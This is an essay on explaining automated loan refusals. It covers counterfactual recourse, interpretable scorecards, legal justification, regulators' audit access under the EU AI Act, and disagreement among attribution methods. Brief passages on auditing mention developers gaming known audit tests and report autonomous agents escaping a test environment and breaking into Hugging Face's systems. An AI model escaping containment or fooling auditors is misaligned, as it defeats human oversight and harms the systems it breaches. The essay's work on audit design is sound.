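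A lender can at least tell applicants when a refusal is hard or impossible to reverse. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) identifies such refusals by measuring the chance that a random change to one input would get the person approved. For one refused borrower, only two inputs, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could lead to approval if changed. An explanation built from the highest SHAP scores gave a different list. Both lists might be accurate, but the applicant could act only on the first.

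Barocas and colleagues warn that if a refusal depended mostly on race or age, an explanation limited to inputs the applicant can change would hide this and suggest that the applicant controlled the result. A lender could avoid that by sending two lists, one of the factors that counted most and one of the steps the applicant could take.

### Advice that expires

An applicant who spends a year raising their income to 44 thousand may find that the bank has retrained its model and now requires 47 thousand. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for that applicant, or a contract that guarantees the loan if they meet the stated terms within a set period. Such a promise would be very useful to applicants, but it would commit the bank to lending on outdated terms in a recession. Banks would probably respond by asking for larger changes than the current model requires.

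Researchers have tried to make the advice more durable. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and together they are called a Rashomon set. *ElliCE* (2026) approximates this set and searches for a change that would reverse the decision under every model in the approximation. This protects an applicant if the bank replaces its model with another from the approximated set. The protection isn't guaranteed if borrowers' behaviour changes and the best new model falls outside that set.

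People's responses to the advice can make it stop working, as König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They imagine a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where people publish code. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill, so the retrained model will give it less weight, and candidates who followed the advice will be rejected again.

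In a test based on college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the researchers retrained the model. It didn't fall for people whose advice covered only changes that would make them better qualified. The researchers had deliberately made cosmetic changes the easier option, so a drop this large may not be typical.

König and colleagues conclude that organisations should recommend only changes that improve a person's qualifications. A bank following this rule might recommend a higher income but not more years at the same address, which people can fake by keeping an old address on paper. The rule can still fail, as in one constructed case where so many weaker candidates earn the recommended degree that a retrained model starts rejecting people who have it.

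### A route to approval doesn't make a refusal lawful

Suppose the bank had also deducted points for something it found on the applicant's social media, which lenders shouldn't use under Austrian law. The bank could still truthfully say, "You would have qualified with an income of 44 thousand," and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that it had used social media. The explanation would meet the third aim of Wachter and colleagues, helping the applicant get a better result next time, but not the second, giving the applicant grounds to contest the decision.

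In their law school experiment, for example, the counterfactuals for two Black students combined a higher exam score with being white, which revealed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the white students mentioned only exam scores, although the same network had produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual that omits race is no evidence that race didn't matter. A filter that removed unchangeable inputs would have hidden the network's use of race from the Black students too.

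### What would show that a counterfactual is enough

Paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the use of counterfactuals under the GDPR. But counterfactuals, like SHAP scores, do not explain the AI system's role in the decision, which Article 86 of the AI Act also covers. They also do not necessarily give the principal reasons that US law requires.

Where the law accepts counterfactuals, a lender should be able to prove that each one was true when it gave it. Wachter and colleagues recommend computing them at the time of the decision or keeping a copy of the model, so that someone can check them later. A regulator could test whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions by submitting applications with planted mistakes, such as a missed payment that never happened, and counting how often the explanation mentions the false item.

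Lenders' records are needed to test whether the advice works, alongside experiments on whether people understand it. Barocas and colleagues called in 2019 for research that follows applicants over time to see which changes led to approval. A lender could start by counting how many people made the change it recommended and applied again, and how many of those got the loan. If most were refused again, it would be hard to call the explanations meaningful, even if every counterfactual was correct on the day the lender sent it.

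## The view that consequential decisions need interpretable models or stated justifications

Attribution scores and counterfactuals both come from an extra calculation on a model that nobody can read. Some critics think the law should require more than that for important decisions. Computer scientists among them want lenders, courts and hospitals to use models that people can read directly. Some lawyers instead want lenders to justify their decisions with legally acceptable reasons, however the software reached its result.

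### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for interpretable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants misinforms the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

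A model built to imitate another can also match its outputs while relying on different inputs. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

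This argument works well against methods such as LIME, but less well against counterfactuals, which don't imitate the model. One of Rudin's complaints about counterfactuals is that they don't help people combine a model's output with information the model lacks.

Readable models make that easier. A loan officer who learns that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake can add 10 points back to the score of 44 and approve the loan. With a neural network, the officer would have to guess how much the mistake had counted. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file. With the loan formula's three inputs, the figure would be about 3%.

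### Scorecards and explainable boosting machines

The loan formula is already the kind of model Rudin recommends. It is a scorecard, a short list of factors with whole-number points, and the −2, −10 and +6 are the calculation itself. A bank could choose such points by hand, but software can also choose them from past cases by looking for the scorecard that makes this sum as small as possible:

Share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of factors

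Here λ is the penalty for each extra factor. If it is 0.01, a factor stays in only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the points have to be whole numbers. If each factor can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points, 20 factors allow more than 10²⁶ scorecards. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is quicker, but Rudin warns that the result tends to be less accurate.

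A program called RiskSLIM produced a scorecard to predict whether people leaving prison would be arrested within three years. Four of its five factors, such as having two or more previous arrests, add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A total of 1 means a predicted risk of 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Another program, CORELS, produced three if-then rules that use only age, sex and previous offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

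An explainable boosting machine is more flexible, because it learns a curve for each input and adds up the results:

Score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address)

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe how the model is trained. The computer fits a very small decision tree to the current errors using income alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. It does the same with missed payments, then with years at the address, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. The small trees for income add up to one curve, which people can plot and read.

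In the loan formula, the three curves are straight lines. In a trained machine, the income curve might instead level off at 60 thousand, so that extra income no longer raises the score. The machine can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as the earlier example's 12-point penalty for a missed payment combined with a short time at an address.

Even with a readable model, a lender still has to choose which reasons to put in a refusal letter. The loan formula gave two different lists of principal reasons, depending on the comparison group, and an explainable boosting machine would have the same problem. But anyone who has the model can recalculate both lists.

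### How much accuracy readable models lose

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful inputs such as income. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results and then correcting the data.

Credit researchers usually measure a model's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

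Schwartz and colleagues trained models on loans from the US platform Lending Club and tested them on later loans. The explainable boosting machine did slightly better than XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum and remains standard in the industry, came close behind. The researchers hadn't tuned the models extensively, and more tuning might have improved XGBoost's results.

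Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found that logistic regression did much worse on Taiwanese credit card data. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 was the most accurate, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, a program similar to XGBoost. TabPFN-3 is very different from a scorecard. It is a neural network pretrained on a huge collection of tables, many of them artificial, and it uses a lender's past loans to score new applicants without further training. In a separate test on six of the datasets, the researchers removed defaults to see how the models performed when defaults were rare.

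| Data | Readable models | Opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (Schwartz and colleagues) | Explainable boosting machine 0.674; logistic regression 0.665 | XGBoost 0.669 |
| Taiwanese credit cards (Kanziga and colleagues) | Logistic regression 0.719 | XGBoost 0.775 |
| Six loan datasets, 15% defaults (Baesens and colleagues) | Logistic regression 0.716 | TabPFN-3 0.783; CatBoost 0.770 |
| The same six, 0.25% defaults | Logistic regression 0.689 | TabPFN-3 0.718; CatBoost 0.683 |

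On the Taiwanese data, XGBoost would rank about 56 more pairs of borrowers correctly in every thousand than logistic regression would. That is a lot of accuracy to give up. A lender using logistic regression would refuse more people who would have repaid, or charge its customers more to cover extra defaults. An explainable boosting machine may well give up less accuracy, but Baesens and colleagues didn't test one.

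In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on additive models with pair terms. Across 300 datasets, their model ranked 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories and 11th of 29 at predicting quantities. They also removed one region of the data from training and tested the model on that region. Its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, an alternative to XGBoost, on 18 of 22 datasets. Lenders often meet applicants unlike their past customers, but none of the 22 datasets concerned loan defaults.

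The model in that study is readable mainly in principle, because it includes a term for every pair of inputs. The Taiwanese data has 23 inputs, which would produce 253 pairs. Applicants won't plot all of these terms, though a regulator could.

Lenders can also keep an opaque model and restrict it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, forced tree-based credit models to respond to inputs in the expected direction, so that, for example, more debt could never make someone look safer. This reduced AUC by between almost zero and 2.9% on five datasets, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large ones. The constraint prevents some absurd reasons, as does the similar rule in the Wells Fargo network, but people still can't read the resulting model.

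An average loss can hide larger losses in difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a system for allocating donated kidneys that decided 93.5% of cases with readable rules. Its decisions scored 9.1% worse on average than XGBoost's on the study's own measure of bad outcomes. About two thirds of that gap came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the system's two readable models qualified to decide.

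A lender might therefore use a scorecard for clear cases and let a complex model help with the rest. Kanziga and colleagues built a similar system, a logistic scorecard with an XGBoost correction, that matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. But some applicants then get a more readable score than others. In a test on East African survey data, the share of people for whom the opaque correction played a large part was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than among urban people. For people with at most primary education, the gap was 32 points. The researchers' measure tends to count low scores as less readable, which may account for part of both gaps. The data also recorded who had a bank account, not who defaulted.

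Rudin suggests two laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A lender, for example, could often escape the stricter law by showing that its black box was slightly more accurate. The milder law looks more useful, because regulators would get figures for the lender's own customers and could judge whether the extra accuracy justified using a black box.

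Lenders would need to try more than one interpretable method. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found that none was consistently best at classifying cases. Models that minimize the number of terms or rules also took much longer to train.

### Text, images and unexplained inputs

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data. A scorecard can't replace the language model that drafts the bank's loan memos, because the meaning of a sentence depends on many words together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such complex interactions dominate. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

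A bank could limit the problem by using the language model only to extract facts, such as income, from documents, and scoring those facts with a readable formula. The applicant could check the facts. But if the language model also rated how trustworthy the applicant sounded, and the formula used that rating, the decision would be opaque again.

Even a short formula can use inputs that nobody has explained. The loan formula's points for years at an address might reflect financial stability, or they might mostly penalise recent immigrants. *FlagGAM* (2026) warns that the readable rules its method learns may reflect bias or faulty measurement, and that users shouldn't treat them as causal without expert checks. The three CORELS rules don't mention race, but they use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in Rudin's account of COMPAS.

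Schwartz and colleagues found that one pair term in their own explainable boosting machine made people with high salaries and small loans look riskier than people with low salaries and large loans. Because they could see the term, they could question it, and they found that leaving out all such pairs barely reduced accuracy. They recognised the pattern as wrong because they knew something about lending. An interpretable model lets people see the reasons for its predictions, but they need some other standard to judge whether those reasons are good.

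### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the software

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, takes the law as that standard. He separates how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to show that the facts and the law support the ruling, but doesn't have to report the brain activity or moods that led to it. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score likewise can't simply say that the score decided.

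Górski relies mainly on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which Austria's new credit law implements. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear explanation whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. This is a lower threshold than the GDPR's, which requires a decision "based solely on" automated processing. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Górski argues that a purely technical account can't do this, and that the directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit.

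A justification of the kind Górski wants would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the result. The bank might write that the applicant missed a payment in March, that its policy treats a recent missed payment as a sign of difficulty in repaying, and that the applicant's income and three years at one address do not outweigh it. The applicant could dispute any of these steps without seeing the model's weights.

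The same directive limits what counts as a good reason. Lenders must base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A bank would struggle to justify lowering an applicant's score for owning a dog, and it might also struggle to justify considering how long the applicant has lived at an address.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, propose that software build such arguments itself. They point out that legal conclusions are open to challenge, depend on values, and can change when new facts emerge. In computational argumentation, a program represents the reasons on each side and works out which survive the objections. One approach they describe turns an earlier case into three rules, one favouring each party and a third that settles which prevails.

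For the loan, a missed payment would favour refusal and a steady income would favour lending, but the missed payment would normally outweigh the income. An applicant who proved that the bank had caused the missed payment would remove the reason for refusal. A list of similar past applicants would be less helpful, because the applicant would have to work out the rule from the examples. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing the approach in real courts among the open problems.

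### When the stated reason is not the real one

Like a counterfactual, a justification can hide an improper factor. If a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's social media, its staff might look through the file for an acceptable reason and find a missed payment. Their letter would be true and its argument sound, even if other applicants with the same missed payment got their loans. The applicant would spend months disputing the missed payment instead of the use of social media.

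In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's risk model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, according to Prajescu and Confalonieri. An official who had to justify an investigation could have cited a genuine irregularity in a family's file without mentioning why anyone had opened the file.

Górski's comparison with judges provides a partial answer. Judges have hidden motives too, but appeal courts test their stated reasons and can overturn a badly reasoned judgment. A refused borrower, by contrast, can rarely make a bank lend. A model also applies the same hidden factor to every applicant, not just to the cases one prejudiced judge hears.

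Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, using the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to support them. This might make the problem worse because, as Górski acknowledges, such models can produce text that only seems convincing and can present false information as fact.

Under current law, a lender must disclose the real cause of its decision, since both *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the CFPB commentary require an account of what the lender actually did. The lender can add a separate justification but can't give one instead.

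A bank could close the gap by committing to apply its stated reasons to every applicant. If it says that a recent missed payment outweighs a moderate income, it would have to refuse everyone in that position, and a regulator could check whether it did by looking at other applicants' files. But reasons that decided every case would amount to a readable model, so the bank might as well use one from the start. It would still have to defend each part of the formula, including why a missed payment subtracts ten points and a year at the same address adds two.

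## The view that inspection by regulators matters more than explanations to individuals

A refused applicant can't check whether a bank applies its stated reasons to everyone, because doing so requires other people's files. Supporters of inspection think most serious faults in automated decisions are also impossible to check without such files. They would rather have regulators examine whole systems than have lenders write applicants better explanations.

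### Why explanations may help individuals so little

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, argue that individual rights leave too much of the work to the average person. They had made the case at greater length in 2017, warning of a "transparency fallacy" and comparing explanations to online consent. Hardly anyone reads a privacy policy before ticking the box, yet the tick makes it look as if the person agreed. An explanation could similarly make an automated decision look fair, even if the person who receives it lacks the time, money or expertise to use it.

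Explanations to individuals also don't reveal harm to groups. If the loan formula penalises recent immigrants for their short time at an address, each will get a letter that truthfully cites length of residence but doesn't show that the formula disadvantages recent immigrants as a group.

A successful challenge usually doesn't change the system either. If the applicant proves that the missed payment never happened, the bank corrects that applicant's file but still deducts 10 points from everyone else with a missed payment. Edwards and Veale point out that deleting one person's data from a model's training set is also unlikely to change the model much, because it learned from patterns in many people's records.

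Edwards and Veale put more hope in measures that apply before anyone has been harmed, such as impact assessments. Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out an assessment before it starts extensive automated profiling that leads to significant decisions. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. But they feared that assessments would turn into form-filling, and noted that many authorities were short of money and technical staff.

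Viljoen (2021), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues for a bigger change, from individual rights over data to democratic institutions that govern it. Viljoen sees the main wrong as the inequality between people that collecting and using data can create or worsen, which no individual can fix by controlling their own data.

### Kaminski's case for having both

Kaminski (2019) replies in *Binary Governance* that people want algorithms regulated for three reasons. The first is to prevent error and bias, which inspection is well suited to do. The second is to protect dignity, since an automated decision can treat someone as a set of correlations instead of a person. The third is to ensure justification, meaning that someone shows the decision rests on legitimate grounds. Kaminski thinks only individual rights can fully address the second and third. This seems right, because an inspector can confirm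 that the loan formula predicts defaults accurately without giving the refused applicant a hearing or a reason.

Kaminski also argues that inspection works better when individuals have rights. Under the GDPR, impact assessments mostly stay within the company or between the company and the regulator, so outsiders can't easily tell whether either is doing its job. Kaminski suggests that campaign groups and journalists could collect many people's disclosures and look for patterns, though this would be slow and expensive. For example, if a hundred immigrants refused by a bank shared their letters with a consumer group, the group might find that most of the letters mentioned length of residence. That would be a good reason to inspect the bank, but the group couldn't prove discrimination without the files of people the bank had approved.

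Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, propose using impact assessments to link inspection by regulators with explanations to individuals. A bank that has analysed its model for a regulator has much of the material it needs to explain a decision to an applicant.

### What inspectors can examine

An inspector of the loan formula would probably start with the documentation, then query the system. If the system returns 44 for the applicant's data but doesn't return 50 when the years at the address are changed from three to six, the documents describe a different model from the one in use. The inspector might then ask for the model's parameters and training data. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, for example that loan officers can overrule the score but never do.

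Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into levels that later work still uses. Each level allows different kinds of attribution:

| Access | What the inspector gets | Attribution it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the inspector chooses | Feature attribution by changing inputs, as in SHAP and LIME; counterfactuals |
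| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or the values of some neurons | The same, with finer measurements and a partial view of components |
| White-box | Parameters, all internal values and gradients | Gradient-based feature attribution; component attribution, including activation patching |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Data attribution by retraining without some records; influence functions if the inspector also has white-box access |

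Definitions of white-box access vary, so an inspector who is promised it should ask whether it includes the training data, as it does in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access, which lets auditors examine the model's internal values, allows stronger conclusions. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. If nobody can tell from the internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is much better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than a series of even-handed answers. An inspector could similarly check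 whether a credit model represents an applicant's neighbourhood internally.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, the ability to query a system, as the minimum for any audit. Queries provide evidence about the system that people face, work on every kind of model and expose fewer secrets. The two papers are compatible, since Casper and colleagues want auditors to have further access in addition to queries.

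Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access to a model helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, then used a second neural network to estimate how far each model's average predictions differed between two groups. The second network received between 4 and 100 queries with their answers and, in some runs, the model's internal values. More queries and a larger second network improved the estimates more than internal access did.

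In another experiment, the second network had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted the model's answer to a different query. This time internal access was decisive, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most. A regulator that trusts a bank's answers may therefore learn more from extra test cases than from the model's internals, but it needs the internals if it suspects cheating. The models in both experiments were far smaller than many commercial models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to those.

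Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that inspectors can test a model on the company's own servers without being able to copy it, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site. Secrecy may limit what a bank must tell a refused applicant, but it is a weak reason to keep a model from a regulator bound by confidentiality.

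Without legal powers, outsiders depend on what companies choose to show them. *Access Denied* (2025) finds that auditors struggle to get enough good data for statistical tests. Such data was the resource that mattered more in the first of Goyal and colleagues' experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic training documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three standard levels of access. The highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

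A recent investigation shows how restrictive voluntary access can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

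### The powers in the AI Act

Article 74 of the amended EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. They can see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests using the data and documentation have not been enough. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

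Neither of these paragraphs mentions the model's parameters. This omission matters because component attribution needs the parameter values that training produces, and the code that trains a neural network doesn't contain them. An authority could try to get them through its general powers under EU product law, which Article 74 also extends to AI systems.

Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documentation on high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise tests of the system.

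Articles 91 and 92 apply to general-purpose models, such as the language model that drafts the bank's loan memos. The European Commission can ask the developer for documentation. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model using an online interface or other technical means of access, including source code. The author who wants to know about their book can't order an evaluation, though the findings might help.

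In July 2026 the EU expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. According to Cuatrecasas, the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and for systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed. There are exceptions, including for financial institutions. The AI Office would therefore supervise a developer that sells a CV-screening tool built on its own language model, while the national financial supervisor would normally oversee a bank's credit model.

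The new Articles 75a to 75d set out how the AI Office can use this authority. Article 75a lets it inspect premises, order companies to preserve data, and demand access to their systems and explanations of them. In effect, this gives the AI Office a much stronger right to explanation than the applicant has. Article 75b lets it make a company's promises binding. Article 75c allows fines, generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. It also allows daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. Article 75d gives companies the right to see the case file and requires the AI Office to publish its decisions.

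For credit and hiring, these powers will achieve little until the delayed documentation duties start in December 2027.

### When the supplier has the evidence

A bank that owes an applicant an explanation may need evidence from several other companies. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe automated decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often in different organisations. Companies commonly log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, settings or cut-offs behind a particular result. If the supplier has since updated the model, it may be impossible to tell which version produced the refusal.

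A company that deploys someone else's model usually has what *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* calls grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs and instructions but not the parameters or training data. An outside regulator starts with black-box access and needs cooperation to get more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that nobody sees everything, since developers know the internals but users may notice behaviour that never appeared in testing.

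One of the better arguments for inspection is that a market surveillance authority can question the provider as well as the deployer, whereas an applicant can use Article 86 only against the deployer. If a high-risk system runs on a general-purpose model and the authority can't get the information it needs about that model, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. But an authority can't inspect records that nobody kept, so rules on logging model versions may matter as much as inspection powers.

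The UK has no equivalent arrangement. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to spot or prevent harm. It also found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but none coordinates them, leaving some people without redress. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and for responsibility to fall on those best placed to prevent harm.

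### Staff, tools and the proposals of financial supervisors

A new regulator would still need people who can test a neural network. Under the AI Act, the Commission must designate testing centres that can advise national authorities, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. A national authority that investigates a compliant company may have to cover its own costs.

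Banking supervisors have more experience of inspecting models than most regulators, because they have long reviewed the ones banks use to measure risk. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reviews six guidelines on such models from five countries. Most don't mention explainability but imply it, for example by requiring independent staff to check whether a model is sound. The paper warns that these requirements would be hard to meet with complex AI models, and that explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

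Even so, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the banks manage the risks. They suggest tighter limits on models that determine a bank's capital, the funds it must hold against losses. One option is an output floor. If the standard rules require 100 million and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least 70 million, whatever its model calculates. They also want supervisors to train their staff to evaluate AI.

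The paper summarises similar ideas from insurance supervisors. Insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, or deploy it only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risks are high or those tools have limitations, insurers could consider a simpler model. Supervisors should also get explanations that are more technical than those given to policyholders.

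An output floor protects a bank's depositors from a bad model even if nobody understands the model, but it does not help an applicant who is wrongly refused credit because of it. A bank can turn away many reliable borrowers and stay solvent. Financial supervisors will therefore have to look for harms that have not been their main concern, or member states will have to appoint a different authority, as Article 74 allows.

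### What would show that inspection works better

Researchers could compare inspection with individual rights by planting mistakes, a method that could also test counterfactuals. They would put false records in some applicants' files and build faults into the model, such as an excessive deduction or the use of social media data. Volunteers playing refused applicants would get explanations and advice from a consumer group, while some inspectors would get more access than others. The researchers would then count the faults each side found and record what it cost to find them. Inspectors would probably find more of the faults in the model but miss most of the false records, since they can't know whether a stranger missed a payment.

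With real lenders, it would be better to measure success by how many people got a corrected decision, and how soon, than by the number of inspections or fines. If a regulator makes a bank fix its formula for future customers, that doesn't help the people the bank has already refused unless it reopens their applications.

Regulators should also record what prompted each inspection. If many successful inspections began with a complaint from someone who had read the explanation they were given, weakening individual rights would leave inspectors with fewer leads.

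## Whether feature attributions truthfully report how a model decided

A bank can truthfully tell a refused applicant that length of residence was the main reason. Using the same model, it can just as truthfully tell the same applicant that a missed payment was. The answer depends on the baseline. So far, the Shapley values for the applicant with 44 points have come from a comparison with the bank's average applicant. Suppose approved applicants average an income of 44 thousand, no missed payments and five years at their address. Comparing the applicant with them gives different values:

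| Input | Applicant | Compared with all applicants (average score 57) | Compared with approved applicants (average score 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 38 | −2 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −5 | −10 |
| Years at address | 3 | −6 | −4 |
| Total | | −13 | −20 |

Both columns are correct, and anyone can check them against the formula. One explains why the applicant scored lower than most applicants, and the other explains why they scored lower than people who got loans. The formula doesn't determine which comparison to explain, because it adds up points without comparing the applicant with anyone.

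A lender that must by law give "principal reasons" presumably has to explain why it refused the loan instead of approving it. Comparing the applicant with all applicants can fail to explain this. If the bank's average applicant scored 40, the applicant with 44 would be above average and the attributions would add up to +4, which doesn't explain a refusal. Approved applicants are a better baseline, but many of them pass by a wide margin. In this example, they average 20 points more than the applicant, who needed only six more to pass. This is a reason to compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, although US lenders may also use all applicants as the baseline.

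In the EU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. If a bank scored an applicant without comparing them with anyone, but its explanation relies on a comparison, it should therefore say that it made the comparison only for the explanation, and say whom it compared the applicant with. The same probably holds for explanations under the 2023 consumer credit directive, whose language is so similar to the GDPR's that Górski treats the GDPR as a guide to it.

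### Blaming an input that the formula never uses

Software that calculates Shapley values has to estimate what the model would output without a given input, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose the bank's files also record years in the current job, which the formula ignores. Half of the applicants have spent three years in their job and three at their address, and the other half have spent nine years in each.

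One version of the method replaces a missing value with one from a randomly chosen applicant. It gives the address −6 and the job 0. Another version uses only values consistent with the applicant's known details. Someone with three years in their job must have three years at their address, so knowing either figure lowers the expected score by 6 points. This version splits those points equally, giving each −3. The missed payment, at −5, becomes the main reason, and the letter might also list the applicant's job history, which had no effect on the score.

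Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in credit data. The first version suits a law that requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually considered, but it may run the model on combinations of inputs that no real applicant could have.

### Six methods, one prediction

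Attribution methods also differ in what they measure. The plain gradient of the loan formula is 1 for income, −10 for missed payments and 2 for years at the address, so missed payments rank first. Gradient × Input multiplies each of these by the applicant's value and gives 38, −10 and 6, so income ranks first. Shapley values based on the average applicant put years at the address first. Since these methods disagree even about a formula with three terms, their disagreement about a neural network doesn't in itself show that any of them is wrong.

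Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies to study how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

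The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a form of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, text and images. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only inputs in the same position on both lists. In the loan example, the top two reasons are address and missed payment with one baseline, and missed payment and income with the other, so feature agreement is 0.5 and rank agreement is 0.

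For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news text, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated image patches as the inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. So how much the methods disagree depends a good deal on the data and on what counts as an input.

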